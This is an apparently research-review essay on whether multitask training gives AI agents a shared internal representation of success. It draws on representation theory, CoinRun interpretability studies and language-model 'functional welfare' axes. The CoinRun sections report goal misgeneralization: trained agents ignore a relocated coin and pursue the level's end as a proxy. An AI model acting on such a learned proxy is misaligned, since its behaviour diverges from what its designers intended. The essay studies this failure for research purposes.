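The approximation holds when the two boundaries are close to perpendicular, as random ones usually are when $D$ is large. The right-hand side is proportional to $AA^{\top}$, a matrix of rank $\min(P, D)$. So training strengthens a single dimension with one question and a plane with two. Beyond five questions, new ones mostly reinforce the same five dimensions.

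The rank is only approximate because the approximation gives 0.64 on the diagonal of $M$, where the true value is 1. The missing 0.36 adds a little variance to each of the $P$ dimensions. With ten questions about five variables, each of the five shared dimensions has, on average, four or five times the variance of a leftover dimension. With fifty questions, the ratio is about twenty. This may be part of why extra tasks continue to help after $P$ has reached $D$.

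The experiments roughly follow this account, both on the classifier test of generalisation and on the stricter regression test. Johnston and Fusi also tried less convenient tasks:

| Version of the tasks, with five hidden variables | Tasks needed for over 90% correct (classifier) | Tasks needed for $r^2$ above 0.8 (regression) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer is more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
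| Each task applies in only half of the hidden space | 14 | 14 |
| Each training example has the answer to only one task | 11 | 14 |

The regression result is more surprising, because the training labels gave only which side of a boundary a stimulus was on, not its distance from the boundary. The last row is the most similar to reinforcement learning in many environments, where an agent gets feedback about one task at a time.

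The shared representation disappeared when the tasks had nothing in common. Johnston and Fusi built such "grid" tasks by cutting each hidden variable into two or three ranges, which divides the five-dimensional space into 32 or 243 chambers, and randomly assigning each chamber a yes or no answer. Knowing the answers to one grid task gives almost no help in predicting the answers to another, so $P$ grid tasks need about $P$ dimensions. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not recover the hidden variables, even with 15 tasks. But grid tasks did fairly little harm to the shared representation when mixed with ordinary ones. A network trained on 15 ordinary tasks kept a strongly shared representation while also learning more than 45 grid tasks. The unrelated tasks seem to get their own additions to the code, while the related ones continue to share.

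Johnston and Fusi also trained a version with reinforcement learning. One network, the actor, answered all the questions and received a reward for each confident right answer and a punishment for each confident wrong one. It learned the tasks less reliably than the earlier version, but with around ten tasks it again had a shared representation of the hidden variables.

This result is not evidence about success representations. Each task had its own critic, in a separate network, to predict reward, so the critics had no way to share a code for expected reward. The actor's shared code represented the stimulus, the equivalent of colour and shape.

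### When good answers require a map

Johnston and Fusi's derivation concerns what gradient descent tends to do. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) instead proves what any sufficiently good system must contain, whatever process produced it.

In this setup, the system gets a series of noisy observations of a hidden point in $D$ dimensions, passed through a fixed scrambling function that loses no information. For each of $N$ flat boundaries, it has to report the probability that the point lies above the boundary. The theorem requires at least $D$ tasks, boundaries that face in enough different directions to span the space, and some noise in the observations. Under these conditions, the internal state of any system that reports the correct probabilities must contain the best available estimate of the point. If the output function is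 roughly S-shaped, as is common in neural networks, a linear probe can read that estimate. With many more random tasks than dimensions, the internal state represents the point's coordinates along perpendicular directions.

The proof works like finding your position from your distances to several landmarks. After $t$ observations with noise of size $\sigma$, the correct probability for boundary $i$ is

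$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{t}\,(c_i \cdot \mu - b_i)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the unscrambled observations, $c_i$ is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, $b_i$ is the boundary's offset, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula can also run backwards, from a probability to a distance. With the values used in the experiments, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $t = 20$, an answer of 84% means that $\mu$ is about 0.045 beyond the boundary. In two dimensions, one such distance narrows $\mu$ down to a line, and a second from a boundary at a different angle gives the exact point. Without noise, every correct answer is 0 or 1 and the distances are lost.

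The trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. With two hidden variables, a linear decoder fitted on three quadrants of the hidden space had a median $r^2$ of 0.96 in the fourth, against 0.97 when fitted on all four. With more hidden variables, this kind of generalisation was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once there were at least as many. Recurrent networks improved gradually in high dimensions, while small GPT-2-style transformers were almost perfect as soon as the number of tasks reached the number of variables, $D$.

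I would put a lot of weight on this result if agents answered all their tasks at once. The theorem works because anyone who saw all $N$ probabilities together could compute the hidden point's coordinates from them. But an agent in a maze only has to produce its next move there, without also having to say what it would do in a shop.

### Seven kinds of question about cities

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) uses a setup closer to how language models learn. He trained small transformers to complete short text queries about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. The seven kinds of query include finding the distance between two cities and determining whether the line joining one pair crosses the line joining another. The models never receive the cities' coordinates.

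Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in quite different ways depending on the task. Distance produced thread-like structures, while angle produced a roughly flat sheet. Models trained on two tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Park measured this similarity with CKA, averaging only over pairs of models that shared no tasks. The score rose from one task to two. In the later layers it levelled off near 0.85 at two to three tasks, but in an earlier layer it was still rising. The single-task models reached high accuracy on their own tasks, so poor training doesn't explain the difference.

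The levelling off fits Johnston and Fusi's $\min(P, D)$ well, because a city has two coordinates. The match may be a coincidence, though, since most of Park's tasks already depend on both.

Two other findings matter for training agents in stages. The arrangement of the cities was nearly fixed after the first 15% of training, although accuracy kept improving for much longer. What a model learned later also did not always become part of the shared map. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on queries from a single task about 100 invented cities in the middle of the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on angles, the model could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances.

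Models trained only on distance were also the least similar to the other single-task models, and Park calls such tasks "divergent". When he fine-tuned models on pairs of tasks, pairs that included distance often did worse than the better of their two tasks alone, though he had expected them to roughly match it. A coordinate probe fitted on the real cities also misplaced the invented ones by nearly ten times as much when the fine-tuning included distance. The invented cities' location didn't cause these errors, because a model trained on them from the start placed them as accurately as any others.

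So a network can use a shared map for seven tasks and still store new information elsewhere. If success codes behave similarly, an environment added late in training could get a separate code even in an agent that already has a shared one. Park's results come from small models with one architecture in a synthetic world, and he describes them as partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis. They also mostly concern convergence between models.

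Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect in a newer study, *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. They trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks about whole numbers or about permutations (orderings of a list), and fitted probes for properties the networks had never trained on. For whole numbers, the average $R^2$ in transformers rose steadily from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen, but a simpler type of network showed no such trend. For permutations, it rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, then fell to 0.301 with sixteen. An untrained transformer scored 0.215, so training on a single property had, if anything, made the others slightly harder to read.

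For pairs of models that had each trained on four permutation properties, with none in common, average CKA was between 0.27 and 0.36, far below Park's 0.85. It did not rise consistently when the two sets of properties were more closely related. A likely reason is that a list of up to 30 items has many more hidden variables than a city, so four tasks determine much less of its content.

In one of their transfer tests, they fine-tuned transformers on twenty examples of subtracting 1 from a number. Models previously trained on eight tasks reached 72% accuracy, compared with 0.3% for models trained on four. But the eight tasks included adding 1, and without it accuracy fell to 17%, so much of the apparent benefit of diversity came from that one closely related task. Adding tasks also meant less practice on each, because total training stayed the same. Accuracy on addition fell from 86% with eight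 tasks to 35% with sixteen.

### Is success a hidden variable that environments share?

All of these experiments concern features of the inputs, such as a berry's colour or a city's location, which stay the same whatever the question is. Success depends on the goal as well as the situation. For example, standing at the maze's exit is a success only if the job was to get there. The three-job agent's inputs don't overlap either, since no maze square is also a shop page, and there is no obvious quantity that the inputs from the maze, the code repository and the shop all reflect in different ways.

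Seen this way, recognising success in different environments looks more like the grid tasks than the ordinary ones. Johnston and Fusi's network did combine tasks that each applied in only half of the hidden space, but it could connect those halves because they were random and overlapped heavily. The maze and the shop have no such overlap.

Success could still be a shared variable because the agent may respond to it in similar ways across environments. When an attempt is going badly in a maze, a repository or a shop, it often helps to check the last step, go back, or try something else. If the agent makes these choices through the same outputs everywhere, such as writing "that didn't work" before changing its approach, then each output is a task that depends on the same hidden variable, how well the attempt is going. The reasoning behind $\min(P, D)$ would then apply across environments.

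On this account, the number of environments matters less than whether they reward similar reactions to success and failure. Adding a hundred environments would create no pressure towards a shared code if the agent never needed to judge its own progress in them, while adding ten in which it must constantly decide whether to persist might create a lot. None of the small-network studies above tested this.

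### The effect of a shared value head

Some training algorithms could supply a more direct pressure. They train a critic to predict the value function, and the critic often ends in a linear value head, which computes

$$V = w \cdot h + b$$

from the activations $h$, using one weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$. What follows is reasoning from this formula and not an experimental finding.

Suppose the maze, the repository and the shop all use the same value head, and its predictions are accurate. Expected reward must then be readable along the single direction $w$ in all three environments. Training also pushes activations that way. If the attempt's actual return is $R$ and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(R - V)^2$, a gradient step on the activations adds

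$$\mu\,(R - V)\,w$$

This is Johnston and Fusi's update with only one output. An unexpectedly good result in either the maze or the shop moves the activations along $w$. If each environment had its own head, the activations would move along a different direction for each one, and randomly initialised directions are nearly perpendicular in a layer with thousands of dimensions.

A shared head would still not guarantee unification. Split the success direction in environment $e$ into a part along $w$ and a remainder:

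$$v_e = a_e\,\frac{w}{\|w\|} + u_e, \qquad u_e \perp w$$

The value head constrains $a_e$ but not $u_e$. If the private parts $u_e$ are perpendicular to each other and three times as long as the shared part, the cosine between two environments' success directions is only $1/(1 + 9) = 0.1$. The head could also add up three separate success codes, as a probe fitted on all three environments can. The pressure toward a shared representation is strongest at the layer the head reads, so earlier layers might stay fragmented.

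Whether tasks share a value direction, and where, also depends on the critic's design. If the critic is a separate network, any shared direction will be in the critic and not in the agent. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multi-task agents use either one head or separate heads on top of a common representation. The method in *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) learns shared features but gives each task its own value weights. Such an agent can share nearly all of its representation of the inputs across tasks and still have a different value direction for each task.

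A shared critic can hinder learning. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that train in many variants of one task, such as the levels of a game. In one of their examples, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in an easy variant and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. An agent that chooses at random can expect 0.9 in the easy variant and 0.2 in the hard one, but a critic that doesn't distinguish the variants predicts the average, 0.55. The best action in the hard variant then earns less than predicted, so the update makes it less likely, while the worst action in the easy variant earns more than predicted and is reinforced. The agent still learns the best action eventually, but more erratically. Across 16 video games, giving the critic a separate head for each training level improved the overall normalised score on unseen levels by 40.8%.

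The averaging problem should be smaller for the three-job agent, because mazes and shops are easy to distinguish from the critic's input, so a critic with a single head could predict different values for them. But if separate heads work better in practice, engineers will use them, and there will no longer be pressure towards a single value direction.

GRPO removes the value head because it compares attempts with each other instead of with a predicted reward. A shared success representation could still develop because it helps the agent choose its next action, but GRPO doesn't directly train the model to represent expected reward the same way across environments. So two copies of a model trained in the same three hundred environments could differ in how unified their success representations are just because one had a shared value head and the other used GRPO. Nobody seems to have run that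 comparison.

### Recognising the environment and keeping solutions separate

The counting argument is weaker when a network can tell which environment it is in. In a small example, Vafidis and colleagues trained a recurrent network on two tasks that used the same two streams of evidence. One task was to say which stream was stronger, and the other was to say whether their sum was above zero. This time, the network received a signal indicating which task it faced, and it only had to answer that one.

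The network learned a separate solution for each task, in different regions of its activation space. Each solution was a line of stable states, which apparently tracked the difference between the streams in one task and their sum in the other. The two hidden variables were no longer decodable. If the network had needed to answer both questions at once, the theorem would have required it to represent both variables, because the two boundaries together span the plane.

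Alternating between types of task is probably not enough to cause this split. In another experiment, Vafidis and colleagues alternated batches of flat-boundary and curved-boundary tasks, and the network still developed a shared representation, with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 in the quadrant left out of the fitting. However, each batch required many answers about the same point. Agents trained in many environments look more like the network with the task signal. For example, a large language model can recognize a maze from the prompt almost immediately and use whatever solution it has for mazes.

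Lack of space wouldn't force the network to use a shared representation either, since three hundred perpendicular success directions would take up less than 4% of the dimensions in a layer with 8,192. Huh and colleagues also accept that narrow systems may not converge. They point out that predicting protein structures and keeping a car in its lane might have little in common, and that special-purpose shortcuts can be more efficient than a general representation.

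The disadvantage of separate codes is more likely to be slower learning. If every environment has its own success code, the agent also has to learn separately in each one when to continue and when to turn back. This may matter little with three environments and plenty of practice in each, but with three hundred environments and only a few attempts in each, an agent that can reuse one mechanism should learn faster. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that brains might similarly start with separate solutions as a quick fix and develop shared ones as tasks accumulate. If that is right, unification should depend on the amount of practice per environment as well as the number of environments.

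## What changes inside game-playing agents as their training levels or tasks multiply?

Researchers have rarely increased the number of settings an agent trains in and then looked inside it. The closest experiment, from 2020, uses a single video game, CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the right end of a level. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train on as many as they like. This is a narrow kind of diversity because the levels are all variants of one environment, but the experiment does examine an estimate of success.

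### From 100 levels to 100,000

The coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, so the agent's value function is roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level. To find which things on the screen raise or lower this estimate, the researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output into contributions from the parts of a hidden layer. They then condensed the contributions into a few features. In an agent trained on a constant supply of new levels, many of these features matched objects in the game. One responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

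The agent also relied on these features. When researchers edited its weights to erase the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure barely changed. The edited agent could still detect buzzsaws to some extent, because the unedited agent lost even more levels to them, 32%, when the researchers made them invisible.

The researchers then trained agents on fixed sets of levels, two agents for each set size. Two raters independently judged eight features in each agent, scoring how consistently each feature focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

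| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (two agents) | Features judged interpretable (range of four ratings) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62–64% | 4–53% | 20% |
| 300 | 67–68% | 6–23% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73–75% | 10–21% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 24–45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97–98% | 54–90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 75–90% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 70–96% | 84% |

Every agent completed over 99% of its own training levels, so the agents trained on few levels were not just bad at the game. The rise in interpretability is large but uneven. For one of the 100-level agents, one rater judged 53% of the features interpretable and the other judged 9% interpretable. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, the average rating didn't rise, although the agents were already getting better at unseen levels.

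The value function is more relevant here than the ratings. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly as the level went on, and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. The researchers suspect that this agent had memorised how long each level takes. If so, its estimate of success depended more on elapsed time, while agents trained on many levels based theirs on the coins and hazards in view.

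That is still not evidence of unification. Each of these agents has a single value head, so expected success can be read along one direction whether the agent trained on 100 levels or 100,000. The ratings cover features in a much earlier layer, which mostly represent objects. Interpretability is also a separate property from unification. An agent trained on three jobs could have a fully fragmented representation of success, with perfectly interpretable features for "exit near", "tests pass" and "right item in basket", while a unified agent could compute its single success direction from features that nobody can interpret.

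The researchers propose a "diversity hypothesis", which links the interpretability of features at a given level of abstraction to the variety in training at that level. For example, features that detect objects should be interpretable if the arrangement of objects varies enough in training, and not otherwise. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and they found interpretable features mainly in the layer that detects objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the features in lower layers seemed to be mostly memorised combinations of colours. They reason that training doesn't push a network to learn general features if memorised ones work. They don't expect variety always to be enough, because features also have to be relevant to the task.

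The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven" and acknowledge flaws in the experiment. The raters did not see the number of levels but could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value graphs. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which introduces some selection bias. The researchers tried to extend the result by randomising the game's graphics to add visual variety, but a technique for visualising low-level features worked no better than before. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged against what the task requires, since an agent can still play CoinRun using simple visual shortcuts.

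### The coin that never moved

In CoinRun's ordinary levels, the coin always sits next to the wall at the end. Seeing both might raise the agent's value estimate by 2%. The agent could compute that increase by adding 1% for each, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall. Both methods would give much the same estimates on the training levels.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin away from the end of the level. Their agents had trained on 100,000 levels with varied layouts and obstacles. They still avoided the obstacles competently, but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. The team got the same result with the published 2020 agent. When they repeated the feature analysis with the coin moved, there was no longer a feature for coins alone. Several features responded to coins, some of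 which also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground.

A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the coin had little influence on the agent's behavior. The agent, also trained on 100,000 levels, got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

The coin made no discernible difference to the value function either. Langosco and colleagues compared the function's output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, and found that it was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. They then made the end wall passable. The value peaked as the agent reached the wall, so an agent guided by that estimate should have stayed there, but the agent continued through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Its estimate of success had become tied to the wall and its behaviour to moving right,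 even though both used the same visual network.

So even an agent with the same estimate of success in every environment could act on something else.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find coins throughout the level, though they needed some variation in position to generalise this far. The amount of variation needed depends on the game. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the corner of a maze, the agents kept using location as a substitute for the cheese until the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

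Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose an agent always goes right, which is the best policy whenever the coin is at the end. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels where it is somewhere else, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. The agent can lose at most 1 on each exceptional level and loses nothing on the others, so

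$$V^{*} - V_{\text{right}} \leq \alpha$$

where $V^{*}$ is the best achievable average and $V_{\text{right}}$ is what this agent gets. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, it may stop at an agent that ignores the coin. For example, suppose the coin moves in 1% of levels and the agent hits it by accident about 55% of the time. Ignoring the coin then costs about 0.0045 on average. The 2020 agent still failed about one level in 200 after two billion steps of training, a loss of roughly the same size.

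The theorem shows that this failure is possible, not that it is likely, and Langosco and colleagues' 2% result suggests that training often does better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, the gap between what the agent earns on a level and what the best policy would earn there:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. An agent that always goes right has no regret when the coin is at the end of the level and high regret when it isn't, so a generator that selects levels for high regret will keep placing the coin elsewhere. In the grid-world experiments, methods of this kind were more robust than random sampling, though they still failed in some cases.

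The number of environments could therefore matter less than whether they separate success from the things that usually accompany it. If nearly every successful attempt in a maze, a repository or a shop ended with a similar confirmation message, training on a hundred more such environments would do little to teach the agent to distinguish the message from success.

### One network with several tasks

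All CoinRun levels have the same goal. In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a single network to control a simulated rat in four different tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping an orb twice with a precise delay. The network had to infer the task from its visual input.

The network has two main parts. A "core" module learns by predicting the value function, and a policy module turns the core's output and sensory information into movements. Training the policy does not alter the core. The core's activity was highly distinct across the four tasks, while activity in the policy layers overlapped more. Running, for instance, produced similar patterns in the policy layers in different tasks. The reasoning about shared value heads might suggest the opposite, that the core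 would be more unified.

The core also seems to contain something like success representations. In the tapping task, one component of its activity tracked the approach to reward, and in the maze, components tracked reaching an orb and discovering the next one. But Merel and colleagues extracted these components separately for each task and did not test whether they matched. Their finding that the core is task-specific comes from its overall activity, which can differ greatly between tasks even if success shifts it in the same direction in all of them. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that value training unifies a whole layer, but it leaves open whether the tasks share a success direction.

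They also varied the depth of the policy module while keeping the number of tasks at four. Networks with one policy layer encoded behaviours much more similarly across tasks than deeper ones did. They attribute this to the smaller networks having to reuse what they had, which fits the idea that spare capacity weakens the pressure to share representations. However, they measured similarity with CKA on behaviours that occur in several tasks, such as running and spinning, so the shallower networks shared a code for movement.

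*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to finding a shared representation of success. Its agents trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world with a huge variety of generated landscapes and goals, such as putting a black pyramid near a yellow sphere. The agents never receive their reward as an input, so they have to work out from what they see whether the goal is currently met.

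The researchers recorded 30,000 episodes across test tasks and, without using any labels, fitted a grid of reference points that spread out to cover the activations. They then checked whether rewarding states clustered on this grid. Classifying states by their nearest reference point gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on rewarding and unrewarding states) of at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A single reference point was enough for over 0.75. In one case study, an object the agent had thrown happened to form a ramp to its target. The agent's value estimate jumped, and its activations came to resemble the pattern at the end of a different, successful task.

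This is suggestive, but the map pooled all the tasks, so an agent that represents success separately for different goals could still score well by using different reference points for them. The single-point result is stronger evidence, although a point that picks out just over half of the rewarding states, with no false positives, would also score over 0.75. The agent might have one success code for many goals, or one for only the most common group of them. Stooke and colleagues also didn't run the same analysis on an agent trained with fewer goals, so we can't tell whether XLand's diversity produced the overlap.

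### Similar representations without more diversity

Representations can be alike for reasons other than diverse training, so a comparison with less diverse training is essential. Wijmans and colleagues trained navigation agents in a realistic simulated apartment to find objects from one of two non-overlapping sets. The visual layers of agents trained on different sets were no less similar than those of agents trained on the same set from different random starts. The same was true when the agents trained in apartments with different layouts.

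The similarity was useful: with the visual layers frozen after training on one set of objects, a new policy learned the other set in fewer attempts than an agent starting from scratch. Each agent had trained on only one set, so training on both can't explain the similarity. It probably arose because all the agents saw much the same rooms and needed much the same information to move through them. The convergence is between models and only in their visual layers, and the researchers warn that their two tasks are quite similar.

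Success codes could resemble each other for equally ordinary reasons. Even if an agent trained in three hundred environments had highly similar success directions, an agent trained in three might have them too.

How well an agent's network represents information can depend more on how the agent uses it than on how often the agent encounters it. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, trained agents in a small maze where a coloured wall sometimes blocked a shortcut, and examined their networks at 36 checkpoints. Agents that saw the wall more often represented it better at first, but the strongest representations eventually formed in agents that had learned to use the wall to plan their route. Representations of location settled early, before the agents' strategies had fully developed. If representations of success behave the same way, they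 may also depend on whether the agent has to act on them, and a researcher who examines only the final checkpoint could miss when they formed.

### Ten to fifty robot tasks

More recent work varies the number of tasks directly but measures other things. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robot arms on 10, 25 or 50 tasks, such as closing a door or pressing a button on a coffee machine. They tracked how often the agents succeeded and how many of the agents' neurons were dormant, meaning almost inactive. Larger networks had more dormant neurons when trained on 10 tasks, but even the large networks had almost none when trained on 50.

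They suggest that a large network trained on few tasks can dedicate neurons to particular tasks and leave others unused, while training on more tasks uses the whole network. That might increase the pressure to share representations across tasks. But the extra neurons could equally well hold fifty separate success codes, and counting active neurons can't distinguish separate codes from a shared one. The design also makes separate codes easy to learn, since the agent receives a label identifying its task and has separate outputs for each task's actions. The 50-task agents also trained for five times as many steps in total, so the number of tasks was not the only difference.

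McLean and colleagues also found that, with 10 tasks, shrinking the critic hurt performance substantially, while shrinking the part that chooses actions hardly mattered. They reason that the critic needs more capacity because it has to fit a different value function for each task. This suggests that estimating success in many tasks takes a lot of computation, but an agent with a unified representation of success would also need much of that computation to recognise progress in each task before representing it in a common way. McLean and colleagues did not measure success representations, and they acknowledge that their tasks are much more alike than different Atari games are.

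### Sixteen recipes or 256

*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a grid world built to control diversity more precisely. The agent must combine and transform objects in the right order to make a target object. The researchers can separately vary the map layout, the objects and the recipe's structure.

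Researchers trained agents on one set of tasks and then switched them to another. The agents' success dropped less at the switch when the first set contained more layouts, objects or recipe structures. For agents that choose actions by predicting value, the researchers also measured prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted value and the sum of the next reward and the value predicted one step later. Increasing any of these three kinds of diversity reduced this error on the first data from the new tasks.

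This is the closest Banyan comes to measuring success representations. Diverse training gave the agents a better estimate of success in unfamiliar tasks, as we would expect if they were reusing a common code. But the error only measures the accuracy of the output. A network could be just as accurate using several codes, each covering a family of recipes, and Seth and colleagues did not examine the activations.

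More recipe structures in the first set helped agents keep or improve their skill on that set while they trained on the second. More layouts or objects had no such visible effect. The researchers point out that an agent can apply one recipe's sequence of steps to any map or set of objects, whereas each new structure requires a new sequence.

Agents then trained on ten sets of tasks in a row. When each set had 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures, success at the end of a set rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With 256 of each, it reached only 0.81 on the tenth, but these agents' success on the first set rose from 0.77 to 0.93 by the end, without further practice on it. The same pattern appeared with larger networks, with a different architecture, and in a physics game called Kinetix.

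Seth and colleagues interpret this as a sign that learning keeps refining what the sets have in common while weakening what is specific to each. If they are right, very diverse training might favour shared success codes even for tasks introduced late. Park's fine-tuned models, however, sometimes stored new cities outside their shared map. The improvement on the first set disappeared when Seth and colleagues gave each set of tasks its own output layer for choosing actions, so the design of the network again made a difference.

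## Do language models already share a success signal across tasks before training on many environments?

The game-playing agents mostly learned to represent success during their training. A language model is trained on many accounts of people succeeding and failing before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already represent that a task is going well in the same way for mazes, code and shopping. Training in more environments might then only connect each new one to this existing signal. In that case, someone who examined only the finished agent would find a unified representation and could wrongly attribute it to the environments.

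The evidence about models before training on many environments is mixed. Two projects from 2026 each found one direction that acts like a general success signal, even in tasks unrelated to the one it came from. Other researchers have fitted directions for correctness or truth separately for each task, and most of these directions have little in common.

### A maze made of emoji

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied what reward does inside a language model when nothing in the task is good or bad in itself. They built a maze from emoji with no obvious emotional associations. In one version, the model gains 20 points for reaching a ruler, loses 10 for stepping on a card index, and loses 0.1 for each step. Receipts mark the ordinary path. At every turn, the model picks one of four compass directions.

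Once models had learned the maze, the researchers averaged the activations for moves that led to each kind of tile. The reward vector is the average for the ruler minus the average for the other two:

$$v_{\text{ruler}} = a_{\text{ruler}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a_{\text{card}} + a_{\text{receipt}}\right)$$

The punishment vector swaps the ruler and the card index. The two vectors were nearly opposite, with a cosine of about −0.85.

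Some of that comes from the formula. If the model represented the tiles as three equally different things, none of them good or bad, the three averages would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine would be −0.5 if each group counts equally. It is harder to attribute the result to the formula in a variant where Han and colleagues subtracted only the receipt average. An equilateral triangle would give +0.5 there, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions.

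They then added the vectors to the activations while models did tasks unrelated to mazes. The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it increased gloomy self-reports, refusals, uncertainty and "pathological backtracking", in which the model keeps abandoning its own reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Without steering, activations lay further towards the reward end when the model answered correctly, on mathematics problems and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. This held among answers given with similar confidence, so the direction seems to reflect more than confidence. Han and colleagues call it a functional welfare axis, an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. They don't claim that the model experiences anything.

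The most important control used copies of the models that had not been trained on the maze. Vectors taken from a trained model had the same steering effects in its untrained copy and also tracked correct answers there, but they did not respond to the ruler and card index emoji. Maze training therefore seems to have connected these two arbitrary emoji to a direction that already meant something like "going well" and "going badly". The effects also appeared in models that had only learned to predict text, so the researchers say that training uses an existing axis rather than creating one.

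The results were similar after swapping which emoji earned the reward, and with different model sizes, model families and reinforcement-learning algorithms. The effects also largely remained when supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, replaced reinforcement learning. So linking a task to the axis may not require reward.

Training in a single environment was enough to produce these effects, which weighs against the idea that diversity builds the shared signal. But the experiment doesn't establish full unification. The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, uses "shared" to mean that one direction affects many behaviours. In the main experiments, Han and colleagues did not train a model in a second environment, extract a separate success direction there and measure the angle between the two directions.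 They also allow that functional welfare might be only part of what reward changes, in which case the rest could be specific to the maze.

Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, repeated the experiment and recorded how the geometry changed during training. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the reward and punishment vectors, averaged over the later layers, fell from +0.15 at step 100 to −0.86 at step 375. In the smaller Qwen3-4B it reached −0.54, only slightly more negative than three unrelated tiles would give. In Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze, it was +0.09. Africa suggests that models that master the task recruit the axis. With two Qwen models and one Llama, we can't yet separate mastery from model family, although Han and colleagues found the effect in more than one family.

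### Having a signal and using it

Other studies also find signals of this kind in language models before reinforcement learning. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. Berg and Kaiser found that directions for valence (how good or bad something is) hardly changed between the base version of OLMo, an open language model, and its fine-tuned versions. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a "pain direction" in 25 models, which separated painful from other content about as well in models with 2 billion parameters as in those with 72 billion. Abdullah and colleagues studied the maze axis itself and concluded that reinforcement learning amplifies it.

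Later training can also make a model's choices respond to a representation it already has. OLMo-2-32B already represented valence after pretraining, but when Berg and Kaiser injected valence into the base model's hidden states, its choices hardly responded. The response emerged during preference training.

Backtracking in reasoning models looks similar. In *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning transcripts and built a direction from its activations on a few words shortly before each point where the reasoning backtracked. Adding this direction to a reasoning model derived from the same base made it backtrack. They interpret the direction as a concept that the base model had already learned to track, but that only the reasoning model had learned to use for backtracking.

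Training on more environments could unify how an agent uses its success signal while barely changing how it represents that signal. Researchers using probes might then find no change between the starting model and the trained agent, while steering would show that the signal now affects the agent's behaviour in environments where it previously didn't. Some of this use probably develops before reinforcement learning, though, since Han and colleagues' vectors already change the behaviour of models that have only learned to predict text.

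### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang and colleagues derived their value axis from a guessing game. The player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or a metaphor, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. The criterion stays the same for several paragraphs, so the player can work it out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 such games, playing the part of Qwen3-8B, and the researchers fed the transcripts to the real Qwen3-8B. To compute the axis, they took the first paragraph after the player had discovered the criterion and subtracted the average activation before the word that satisfied it from the average activation after that word.

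The axis distinguished the "after" words from the "before" words with an AUROC above 0.95 for 25 criteria that were not used to build it. But the "after" words also come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could do well too. All the criteria also belong to the same game, so they are narrow variants of one environment.

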